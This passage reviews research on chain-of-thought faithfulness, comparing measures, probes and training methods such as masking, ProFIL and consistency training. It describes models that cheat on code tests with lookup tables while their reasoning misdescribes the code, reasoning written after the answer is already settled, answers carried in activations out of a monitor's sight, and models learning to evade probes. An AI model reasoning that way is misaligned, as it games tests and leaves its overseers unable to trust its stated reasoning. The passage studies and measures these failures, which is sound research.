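Suppose the unmasked model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without direct sight of the question, they become 0.5 and 0.5, and without the reasoning, 0.8 and 0.2. The two divergences are

KL-DE = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL-Nec = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.11 − 0.07 = 0.04

DE stands for direct effect. A faithful response should have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec, so this one looks unfaithful. The model's preference disappears when it can no longer access the question, but hardly depends on its reasoning.

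Both measures become hard to interpret when the model is nearly certain. In the example, masking the question cuts the odds in favour of the first answer ninefold, from 9:1 to 1:1. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the same reduction would leave 0.991 and 0.009, and KL-DE would be only 0.006. A model can therefore appear to rely less on the question merely because it has become more confident. Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer in one of their trained models, sometimes rising and sometimes falling as entropy increased.

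### Gradient shares

Their preferred measures use gradients. The loss *L* is the negative log-probability of the answer. For every token *t*, they calculate how fast the loss changes when the token's embedding *e*(*t*), the vector that represents it at the input, changes slightly:

*g*(*t*) = |∂*L*/∂*e*(*t*)|

Grad-DE, the question's share, is the sum of *g* over the question's tokens divided by the sum over all tokens. Grad-Nec is the same ratio for the reasoning tokens. If the sums are 6 for the question, 3 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer's tokens, Grad-DE is 6/10 = 0.6 and Grad-Nec is 3/10 = 0.3.

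These shares work better for confident models. With two possible answers, the gradient at every token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave. This factor shrinks as the model becomes certain, but dividing one sum by another cancels it.

But length can distort both scores. Suppose the question has 60 tokens and the reasoning has 30, each with a gradient of 0.1. If the model instead writes 60 tokens of reasoning with the same gradient per token, the sums change from 6, 3 and 1 to 6, 6 and 1. The question's share falls from 0.6 to 0.46, even though each question token matters as much as before. Training could therefore improve both scores just by making the model write more.

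The shares also don't show whether a token raised or lowered the answer's probability. If a wrong hint in the prompt lowers the probability of the model's answer, the hint's gradient still adds to the question's share. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that keeps the sign. It replaces chosen prompt tokens with a neutral one, holds the response fixed, and divides the change in the answer's score among the replaced tokens. If the log-probability of 4,898 drops by 2.0, the method might divide the drop into 1.4 for "62", 1.2 for "79" and −0.6 for a wrong hint.

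Another alternative, from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), uses no gradients. It divides the reasoning into units and estimates how much each one affects the probability of what follows. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its attributions matched the effects of altering the text better than competing methods' attributions did. The method shows which steps matter to later steps, whereas Grad-Nec gives only one figure for the whole chain.

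### Checking the measures against acknowledged hints

To validate their measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept only cases where adding a hint changed the model's answer. Four large language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found an acknowledgment in 89.4% of Qwen's responses and 54.3% of the other model's, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful.

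The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the right order. KL-Nec separated them clearly but ranked them the wrong way round, since removing the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than the other model's. One possible reason is that the hint remains in the prompt when the mask hides the reasoning. A model that openly follows the hint can then still follow it, so its reasoning looks unnecessary.

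With only two models, any measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. Statistical tests on hundreds of responses would show that the models differ, but the difference could come from their size, training or length of reasoning. A better test would compare responses from the same model that acknowledge a hint with those that don't. Acknowledgement is also an imperfect standard, because a model can mention a hint in its reasoning and still take the answer straight from the prompt.

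### Four changes to training

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models rely more on their reasoning. They started from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Computing the update requires running the model on the stored responses again. The paper's four interventions change this second pass and leave the writing and scoring unchanged.

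The update mask prevents answer tokens from attending to the question during the update, so the model has to use the reasoning to make the rewarded answer likely. The model can attend to the question again when it next writes a response.

The gradient mask avoids this mismatch. Answer tokens attend to the question as usual, but the mask removes any gradient that would strengthen those attention links.

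The CoT gradient restricts which positions can change the model's weights. For a layer that multiplies an input *x*(*t*) by weights *W* to get an output *y*(*t*), the gradient is normally a sum over all positions. This intervention keeps only the reasoning positions:

gradient for *W* = Σ *x*(*t*)ᵀ ∂*L*/∂*y*(*t*), summed over *t* in the reasoning

FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the prompt's activations in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to do well despite the disturbance. With a strength of 0.05, a gradient of (0.3, −2, 0.1) produces a disturbance of (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). This training should make the model depend less on fine details of the prompt.

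Parcalabescu and colleagues (2026) change the reward instead. Their method, AtManRL, learns an attention mask that identifies which reasoning tokens matter for a correct answer, and rewards the model for writing reasoning that influences its prediction. Hong and colleagues' probe-based method also changes the reward. Jia and colleagues' interventions need no extra model to supply a reward, so they can be added to training that has only a program to check answers.

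### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

The researchers tested the interventions on three tasks. In the arithmetic task, the prompt included a professor's guess that was correct 75% of the time. In the code task, the model had to repair a faulty program and was rewarded only for passing tests it could see, so it could cheat by listing the expected outputs in a lookup table. The third task, DAPO-Math, used general mathematics problems. Its training prompts contained no hints, but the researchers added wrong hints when testing the model. The CoT gradient was the only intervention they compared with ordinary training on this task, because both masks required too much compute at that scale.

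| Task and model | Question share (Grad-DE) | Shortcut visible in the reasoning | Use of the shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Gemma 3 1B | Lower with all four interventions, most clearly with CoT gradient | More often with all four | Ordinary training increasingly follows wrong hints; CoT gradient gets far more wrong-hint problems right | About 75% for most methods |
| Code repair, Gemma 3 4B | Lower with CoT gradient, update mask and FACT | Much more often with those three; almost never with ordinary training or gradient mask | Lookup tables increase with every method | Nearly 100% on visible tests, about 32% on hidden ones |
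| DAPO-Math, Qwen2.5-7B | Falls steadily with CoT gradient | Hint implicitly present in about 90% of hint-following responses with CoT gradient; declines with ordinary training | Both methods follow wrong hints about equally often | Equal without hints |

Jia and colleagues report most of these results as training curves and don't state figures for the fall in question share. Grad-Nec generally rose where Grad-DE fell. They repeated the code task with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and found the same pattern.

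A model can reach 75% accuracy on the arithmetic problems simply by copying the hint, so performance on problems with wrong hints is more informative. The CoT gradient clearly helped on those problems, but on DAPO-Math it left the model just as susceptible to wrong hints. On code repair, no intervention stopped the cheating, so any benefit in these last two settings is in what the reasoning reveals.

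Even that benefit depends partly on what counts as mentioning a hint. In the arithmetic task, the reasoning "mentions" a hint if it contains the hinted number. Three-quarters of the hints are correct, so a model that solves the problem without using the hint will usually write that number anyway. If the same definition applies to implicit mentions on DAPO-Math, any hint-following response that states its answer in the reasoning would also count. Better evidence is that explicit acknowledgement on DAPO-Math declined under ordinary training but stayed stable with the CoT gradient.

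In the code task, a response counted as revealing its shortcut if the lookup table appeared in the reasoning as well as in the answer. A language-model judge mostly confirmed the ranking of the methods. The paper prints one problem for which ordinary training, the update mask, the CoT gradient and FACT all produced a lookup table, although a comment in the prompt forbade this. Three of the four chains contain the table, and each introduces it as "a corrected version" after describing ordinary bugs. A monitor could spot the cheating, but the explanation misdescribes the code. The model may have learned to draft its answer inside the reasoning and copy it out, which would lower the question's share without changing how the model decided to cheat.

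Jia and colleagues also altered the hint's number on the arithmetic task, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the answer probabilities. They combined the two shifts as

(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

A shift of 0.3 from the reasoning and 0.1 from the prompt would give a score of 0.5, while swapping them would give −0.5. Ordinary training pushed the score further and further below zero, so the number in the prompt came to matter more than the one in the reasoning. With both masks and the CoT gradient, the score stayed near or above zero, and FACT's results were less consistent. These scores are the paper's best evidence that the models computed their answers differently, since copying the hint into the reasoning without then using it would not raise the score. A score near zero still means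 that the prompt matters about as much as the reasoning.

### The route through activations at reasoning tokens

The update mask and the KL-DE mask stop the answer tokens from attending to the question, but the reasoning tokens can still attend to it. Suppose the activation at the colon encodes "implausible" for the sentence about Messi. While the model writes "Messi plays soccer", attention can copy that judgment into the activation at "soccer". The answer token can then get it from there, even with the question masked. KL-DE would be close to zero and the reasoning would look complete, even though the judgment appears nowhere in the text.

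*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) identifies a related problem in theories that assume the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The model also attends directly to the question when it answers. Masking the question blocks this direct attention but leaves activations that earlier layers computed from the question.

Such activations can carry much information that the text doesn't. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' patching experiments, Llama-3.1-8B got about 200 of 1,319 school word problems wrong with its written reasoning. For all but six of these, an activation from the failed reasoning led to the right answer when patched into another run. Patches from failed reasoning succeeded much less often than patches from correct reasoning, and a successful patch doesn't show that the model normally gets its answer from such activations.

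Grad-DE and the masks treat this route differently. The gradient for a question token includes every way a small change to that token could affect the answer while the written words stay the same, so an influence that passes through the activation at "soccer" still counts towards the question's share.

| Test | Answer reads the question directly | Question influences the answer through activations at reasoning tokens | Question influences the answer through the written words |
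|---|---|---|---|
| KL-DE mask | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Grad-DE | Counted in the question's share | Counted in the question's share | Not counted |
| Reasoning text in a fresh run | Blocked | Blocked | Open |

So a fall in Grad-DE, unlike a fall in KL-DE, is some evidence against the hidden route. But Grad-DE measures the effect of small changes, and an early answer that the question firmly determines might not respond to a slight change in one embedding. A verdict about Messi, for example, shouldn't change if the embedding of his name moves slightly towards another player's. Jia and colleagues call their measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

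The interventions could even encourage a model to carry the answer in its activations instead of its written reasoning. With the update mask, a model can earn its reward by storing the answer in activations at reasoning tokens, which the answer tokens can still attend to. The CoT gradient trains the processing at those same tokens. This is meant to improve how the reasoning supports the answer, but the method doesn't require that support to appear in words.

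A low question share also does not resolve the cosine problem. After the model has written "0.8", its answer of 4 can come entirely from the reasoning. Masking the question might change nothing, and the gradient might fall mostly on "0.8" and the multiplication by 5. The response would then score as faithful on these measures, even though the model chose 0.8 to reach the user's answer.

### Giving the reasoning alone to a fresh run

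If the written reasoning is copied into a new context without the question, the model processes the text from scratch and cannot use activations from the original run to carry over an answer. If it still gives the same answer, the text contained enough information to produce it.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters under this restriction. The models had access to the question while writing their reasoning but had to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. On GSM8K word problems, the restricted model scored 57.1%, while a model trained the same way but with access to the question throughout scored 63.3%. The two scored within about a percentage point of each other on synthetic arithmetic, a second set of word problems and school science questions. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice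 knowledge questions, the restricted model scored 55.5% and the unrestricted one 68.7%.

Leaving out the question can lower accuracy even when the reasoning is good. For example, a reader who sees only "Messi plays soccer, and free throws belong to basketball" doesn't know that the task is to judge plausibility, or which letter means "implausible". The gap on MMLU may partly reflect missing details like these. A test that uses the fresh run should therefore restore the instructions and the list of options, but leave out the facts and numbers that determine the answer.

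A fresh run can also succeed because the text contains a code that only the model understands. Viteri and colleagues checked whether other models could use the reasoning their models wrote, and found that it helped even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. They argue that GPT-2 couldn't have decoded a sophisticated code, so the useful content was probably in ordinary language.

But ordinary language can contain an early answer too. If a model settled on 4,898 at the colon and then wrote "the product is 4,898", the fresh run would still succeed. Viteri and colleagues assume that a model can't reliably work out the answer while reading a hard question, so it has to reason in the text. Kudo and colleagues' results on multi-step sums support this. On easier questions, though, such as those about anachronisms, Cox and colleagues could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

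Jia and colleagues take a finished response and measure at the point where the model gives its answer, so they don't probe for early answers. The CoT gradient might remove an early answer, leave it in place but unused, or leave it to shape the written reasoning. Any of these would be compatible with a lower question share.

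## Finding when the answer is settled, and training away the text that follows

To find the step at which a model settles on its answer, a researcher has to read out the answer repeatedly as the reasoning grows. If the answer stops changing long before the text ends, training can discourage the model from writing the rest. Parekh and Goyal did this with a method called ProFIL and reported more faithful reasoning. Whether their result is evidence that the training also changed how the model reaches its answer depends on how they measured faithfulness.

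### Three ways to follow an answer

*Reasoning Theater*, from March 2026, compares three methods of predicting a model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, from an incomplete piece of its reasoning. It tests them on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions have four options each and come from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA.

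The first method is an attention probe, which uses all the tokens so far. The researchers trained it on MMLU responses cut off at random points so that it would work anywhere in the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the best probe was 88.0% accurate, averaged across all positions. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, so the original attention probe had not simply learned to answer the questions itself.

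Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut off the reasoning after some step, mark it as finished, write the start of the answer in the required format, and compare the probabilities of the four answer letters. The model can do some new work while it processes the added words, so a forced answer shows what the model can answer at that point, not necessarily what it had already settled on. The interruption can also disrupt the model. Forced answers from two smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. The models had more text to work with by then, so the interruption is a more likely cause than a loss of information.

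The last method measures what the text alone reveals about the model's answer. The researchers gave the question and the reasoning so far to a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked which answer the first model was heading for. They told this reader not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a preference. If "N/A" counts as a miss, that cautious instruction causes part of any gap between the reader and the probe.

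On one history question, the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had processed the prompt. The model then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while that confidence stayed the same.

### What counts as settled

Suppose a model's forced answers after each of six steps are B, C, B, B, B and B, and its final answer is also B. The model can give its final answer after step 1, but the answer is stable only from step 3. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) places commitment at the first position where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses that lead, provided the text has not yet revealed the answer. Dalton also distinguishes an answer the model can give when asked from one that stays correct at every later check, and excludes forced replies in which the model resumes calculating.

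Parekh and Goyal use a looser rule, in which the commitment point is the first step after which the forced answer is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer. If B is the correct answer in the example, commitment comes at step 1. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random would satisfy this rule at step 1 a quarter of the time.

Their rule also leaves out commitment to a wrong answer, which is often what an overseer most needs to detect. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers scored every option before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. On average across five sets of questions, the model's eventual wrong choice already ranked first by the midpoint and stayed first in 33.8% of the errors.

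Forced answering also works before the first step. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers asked a forecasting model for its answer with no reasoning. On 67% of test questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often when it could reason freely. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those it was trained on, and by less on others.

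### Early on easy questions, later on hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final answers of both large models with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% throughout the reasoning. The best probes did clearly better than chance even while the model was still processing the question. These results are direct evidence of an early answer in a much larger model than those Cox and colleagues tested.

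On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To measure the contrast, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's accuracy through the reasoning, then averaged the difference in slope between the reader's curve and each of the other two. A value near zero means each new piece of text raised both methods' accuracy about equally.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
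|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS's gap on the harder questions is still about half its MMLU gap. The measure also does not capture any constant gap. If the probe rose from 40% to 80% while the reader rose from 20% to 60%, the measure would be zero, even though the text lagged 20 points behind throughout.

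The researchers also used the probe trained on MMLU for GPQA-Diamond, where its average accuracy dropped to 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. The probe could have missed some early answers because it wasn't trained on these questions, but forced answering doesn't depend on that training and shows the same pattern. Also consistent with this pattern, probes generally found the answers to MMLU questions earlier in the DeepSeek-R1 family's larger models, which can presumably recall more of them in one pass.

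*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about difficulty. Across three model families and four reasoning benchmarks, forced answers often stabilized in a single sharp step, and where that step fell depended mainly on the model family. In some combinations of model and benchmark, up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after it. By contrast, the lens readings of Li and colleagues varied more by benchmark than by model. Both results may hold if the timing depends on whether the model can answer in one pass. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ greatly in this respect, while the four reasoning benchmarks may all require some working out.

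### Backtracking and stopping early

When a model writes "wait" or "actually", it may be changing its mind or only imitating someone who is. *Reasoning Theater* used Gemini to mark every point where a model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.020 of these points per step when the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. The rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

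Steadily confident responses contained such moments about half as often as the others did. These rates support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which is that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts.

The timing is even less clear. The researchers defined a belief shift as a 20% change in the probability of the top answer from one step to the next, and looked for backtracking and similar moments within ten steps of a shift. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, these moments tended to come before the shift. The trends changed substantially with the size of the window and the threshold, so a particular "wait" in the text is poor evidence that the answer has just changed.

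High probe confidence doesn't guarantee that an answer is settled either. On a question about Python, the probe predicted an option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that Python 3 works differently, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

If a probe is usually right when it is confident, a system can stop the reasoning at that point and use the probe's answer. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports that this cuts tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, gives somewhat different figures for DeepSeek-R1 in its summary of the paper. Stopping at 95% confidence cut tokens by 67.7% on MMLU while keeping 96.7% of the original accuracy, and by 33.4% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, it cut tokens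 by 61.3% on MMLU and 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

By either set of figures, most of the text the model writes on MMLU adds little accuracy. But the probe reads activations that depend on what the model has written so far, so these savings don't show that the earlier text was unnecessary.

### How ProFIL filters its training examples

Stopping early doesn't change the model itself, but ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), introduced in May 2026, trains the model not to write the surplus text after its answer is settled. Parekh and Goyal applied it to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama version on GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version on MMLU-Redux and ToolUse, which requires planning and making structured calls to software tools.

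They first collect responses from the original model and force an answer after every step. If a response has *T* steps and the forced answer is first correct after step *c*, the performativity ratio is

ratio = (*T* − *c*) / max(*T* − 1, 1)

The ratio is roughly the share of the reasoning that comes after the commitment point. If no forced answer is correct, the ratio is 0. A response counts as faithful if its ratio is at most 0.1, so this tests only temporal faithfulness.

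Parekh and Goyal then train an attention probe to recognise the steps that come after commitment. The probe takes the original model's activations at two layers as input, and its AUC ranges from 0.924 to 0.991 across domains. After training the probe, they freeze both it and this copy of the model.

During reinforcement learning, each response earns a reward *r* as usual. The frozen copy then processes the text of the response, and the probe gives it an average score *p*. The filter compares this score with a threshold *τ*:

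filtered reward *r*′ = *r* if *p* < *τ*, otherwise 0

advantage = (*r*′ − *μ*) / *σ* if *p* < *τ*, otherwise 0

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the filtered rewards for that question. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the probe's score for the second is above the threshold. Filtering changes the rewards to 1, 0, 1 and 0, which have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages would then be 1, −1, 1 and −1, and training would discourage the second response even though its answer is correct. The rule sets that response's advantage to zero, so training ignores it and reinforces the two correct responses with less surplus text.

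The threshold was 0.5 in three domains and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench, where correct answers are rare. By Parekh and Goyal's formula, a lower threshold filters out more correct answers, although they say it avoids filtering out too many.

### A clear fall in one domain out of four

The table compares ProFIL with ordinary reinforcement learning under the same settings. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Domain | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary → ProFIL |
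|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 (0.002 to 0.017) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.008) | 0.778 → 0.830 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.267 (0.199 to 0.349) | 0.076 (0.042 to 0.135) | 0.214 → 0.183 |
| ToolUse | 0.527 (0.48 to 0.57) | 0.468 (0.41 to 0.53) | 0.529 → 0.559 |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 (0.008 to 0.031) | 0.008 (0.003 to 0.020) | 0.624 → 0.624 |

Only LiveCodeBench shows a clear fall. Parekh and Goyal say the GSM8K intervals do not overlap, but the intervals do overlap, and the reported fall of about 100% is a drop from 3 chains in 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux, the number fell from 8 in 500 to 4. Ordinary training had left almost nothing to remove in either domain. ToolUse uses a different rule, which usually places commitment at the first complete tool call, and its intervals also overlap.

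The reported ratio can be converted to counts because, except on ToolUse, it is exactly one minus the share of chains that count as faithful. It therefore seems to be the proportion of chains that the method flags, not the average of the formula. On LiveCodeBench, it corresponds to 35 of 131 chains under ordinary training and 10 of 131 with ProFIL. The size of that fall depends on the cut-off for the probe's score. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the ratio falls from 0.450 to 0.359 with a cut-off of 0.10, and from 0.328 to 0.130 with a cut-off of 0.50.

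According to the abstract, ProFIL preserves or improves accuracy. For LiveCodeBench, the evidence is the best score during training with randomly sampled answers, which was 0.37 for ProFIL and 0.30 for ordinary training. When the final models always picked the most probable token, accuracy was lower with ProFIL, at 0.183 (24 correct programs) against 0.214 (28), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parekh and Goyal trained each condition only once, so none of the intervals reflects how much results vary between training runs.

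A chain that never reaches a correct answer gets a ratio of 0, so a failed chain can look faithful. Parekh and Goyal repeated the comparison using only correct answers for GSM8K and MMLU-Redux and reached the same conclusion. They report no such check for LiveCodeBench, where most programs fail, but a net loss of four correct programs is too small to explain 25 fewer flagged chains.

In another LiveCodeBench result, about 33% of the final programs were correct in the highest-scoring third of ordinary-training chains, compared with 9% in the lowest third. Parekh and Goyal infer that the model writes surplus text when it already knows the solution. But about two-thirds of the high-scoring chains ended in an incorrect program, which is harder to reconcile with the definition. Either the model often reached a working program and then abandoned it, or the probe also gives high scores to chains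 that never reached one.

### Shorter text, outside judges and the frozen probe

To test whether ProFIL lowered the ratio only by teaching the model to write less, Parekh and Goyal trained another model on LiveCodeBench with a length penalty. Its chains were shorter than ProFIL's, averaging 11,349 characters against 11,875, but its ratio was 0.374 (0.296 to 0.459), far above ProFIL's 0.076. Shortening alone therefore doesn't explain the result. They also claim that the penalty produced a worse ratio than ordinary training, but this is less certain because the intervals for those two models overlap.

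Under ordinary training, 31 of 43 high-scoring chains and 2 of 72 low-scoring chains contained a section headed "Approach", "Solution" or "Explanation" that repeated reasoning the chain had already finished. With ProFIL, none of the 131 chains contained such a section.

A separate judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated LiveCodeBench responses without access to the probe's scores. It judged 49% faithful under ordinary training (39% to 59%) and 73% with ProFIL (64% to 81%). Parekh and Goyal also used GPT-4.1 to judge 100 responses per condition, and report that the independent judges agree. The improvement is therefore unlikely to exist only in the probe's scores. But the judges read only the text, and removing a repetitive explanation can make a response look more faithful without changing how the model found its answer.

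Parekh and Goyal also audited the frozen probe, because a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it. They compared the probe's scores with labels from forced answers on LiveCodeBench responses from before, during and after training. The AUC was 1.000 each time, but they don't state a sample size, so it is unclear how much a perfect score means. The same probe achieved only 0.928 on held-out responses from the original model, although one would expect it to do worse on text from a model that has changed.

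The audit cannot show what happened inside the trained model. The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the trained model's text, so the score doesn't depend on the trained model's own activations. Two models that wrote identical text would get identical scores, even if one had its answer before the first word and the other worked it out at step 4. This design also makes the training signal harder to evade, because the trained model can lower the score only by changing what it writes.

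Parekh and Goyal trained a second probe on the updated model, and it gave similar ratios, 0.290 for ordinary training and 0.069 for ProFIL. This addresses their concern that the main metric reuses the probe from training. However, like the first probe, the new one detects text written after the model commits to an answer, not whether the model had an answer before it began reasoning.

In a further test, they steered a model's activations instead of training it, and the ratio stayed between 0.080 and 0.100. They conclude that steering can't replace training. But the ratio was 0.080 at a steering strength of zero, with nothing added to the activations. A model with ordinary training should have scored about 0.267 without steering, so they probably steered the ProFIL model, which had little surplus text left to remove.

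### Removing text without moving the commitment

The formula itself shows why a lower ratio need not mean that the model reaches its answer differently.

| Steps written (*T*) | First correct after step (*c*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0/3 = 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 |

The second row is the ten-step response from the first row with its last six steps deleted. The ratio falls from 0.67 to 0, but the first correct answer still comes after step 4. Parekh and Goyal's example from GSM8K shows the same pattern. The model from ordinary training had the correct answer after step 5 and wrote six more steps, for a ratio of 6/10 = 0.60. The ProFIL model stopped at the commitment point and scored 0.

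The last two rows show that the ratio does not distinguish a model that solves the problem in its first sentence from one that fixed its answer before writing anything. The first forced answer comes after step 1, so *c* can never be less than 1, and both models get the same value. Training could therefore cut a ten-step post-hoc explanation to one sentence, and the ratio would fall from 1 to 0 even though the reasoning was still entirely post-hoc.

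Some of the text after commitment may also be useful checking. In another GSM8K response, the model would first have answered 1,200 feet, but it then subtracted a dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and got the correct answer, 200. ProFIL keeps this correction because it comes before the first correct answer. But a model can't be sure which of its answers are correct, so training it not to check the correct ones could also make it less likely to catch its mistakes. Counting how often the model corrects a wrong early answer, before and after training, would test for this.

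The ratio falls if the model stops sooner or if it settles on its answer later, but only settling later changes when the answer becomes available. Training that removes the text after commitment can therefore lower the ratio without changing when the model commits. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to compare *c* before and after training, starting with a forced answer before the first step.

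## Comparing a model before and after faithfulness training

Testing whether faithfulness training changed how a model reaches its answers requires running the same tests before and after the training. These tests measure how well a probe can predict the answer before the model writes its reasoning, how often steering the model at that point changes the final answer, how often altering the written reasoning changes it, and what the written reasoning discloses. The results are comparable only if the training is the only difference between the two models, and ensuring this takes most of the work.

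### Three checkpoints, several runs and one set of questions

The comparison needs the original model, the model after faithfulness training, and a control that had identical training without the faithfulness term, because any further training changes a model. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to disregard answers suggested by the user. Before the training, suggesting a wrong option made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. After the training, the figure was 3 points. It was 16 points for a control trained on the same number of tokens, using the model's own answers to questions without suggestions. The comparison with the control therefore attributes 13 points of the 20-point fall to the method.

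Repeating the training matters too, because the outcome can vary from run to run. Suppose steering flips 12%, 14%, 15%, 16% and 18% of answers in five trained models. The average is 15%, with a standard error of 1 point. If the results were instead 2%, 5%, 10%, 23% and 35%, the average would still be 15%, but the standard error would be about 6 points. A single run could then have given 2% or 35%. Chua and colleagues averaged eight runs per model. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran each experiment five times and calculated their p-values by resampling both the runs and the test questions.

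The test questions should be the same before and after training, and none of them should appear in the training data. It also helps to separate the questions the original model can answer without reasoning from those it can't. In the first group, the model is likely to have an early answer, so training can change whether it uses that answer. In the second group, which includes sums that need several steps, there may be little to change, so pooling the two groups would dilute the effect.

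Since a guess on a two-option question is right half the time, the original model should answer each question directly several times, with the options in varying order. A model that guessed independently each time would get five out of five right about 3% of the time. The researcher should sort the questions into groups using these answers and keep the groups fixed, because sorting again after training would mean testing each checkpoint on different questions.

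### Training a model to resist a cue

Chua and colleagues call their method bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). They first had the model reason about a multiple-choice question as usual. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give its original response *y* to this altered question *x*′:

loss = −log P(*y* | *x*′), summed over the training examples

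The training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It also reduced the effect of biases absent from the training data, such as a wrong worked example in the prompt. Across eight of these biases, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. On MMLU, coherent but flawed arguments for the biased answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1% of responses.

BCT did not make the model more likely to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning. Chua and colleagues read responses that followed the suggestion and found an acknowledgement in 4% of those from the original model and the control, and in none from the BCT model. BCT improved faithfulness by reducing the suggestion's unacknowledged influence.

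If resistance training succeeds, the suggestion should have less effect inside the model. The activations before the reasoning might become similar with and without the suggestion, or the later layers might stop using the difference. Patching is a better test of this than a probe for the suggested option, which could succeed either way because the suggestion is still in the prompt. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that copying a late-layer activation from a prompt containing the user's opinion into a run on the plain question made models more likely to go along with that opinion, and that the opposite swap made them less likely to. After successful resistance training, the first swap should have little effect.

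BCT doesn't let us predict what will happen to early answers to ordinary questions. A model that already leaned towards "implausible" at the colon for the Messi sentence could lean that way just as strongly after learning to ignore suggestions. Chua and colleagues found that training only on direct answers, with no reasoning, reduced biased reasoning on unseen biases by 30%, against 37% for the full method. They infer that similar mechanisms produce biased direct answers and biased reasoning. For example, a suggestion could shift the model's early answer, which the model then defends in its reasoning. But the model may instead have learned to disregard suggestions in general. They couldn't check which explanation was right because they trained the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gives no access to activations.

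Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with activation consistency training, which reduces the distance between a model's activations on a prompt with a cue and on the same prompt without it. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), the two methods reduced sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) by similar amounts. BCT defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Similar behaviour doesn't imply similar activations, so the result can't show whether BCT also brings the two sets of activations closer together.

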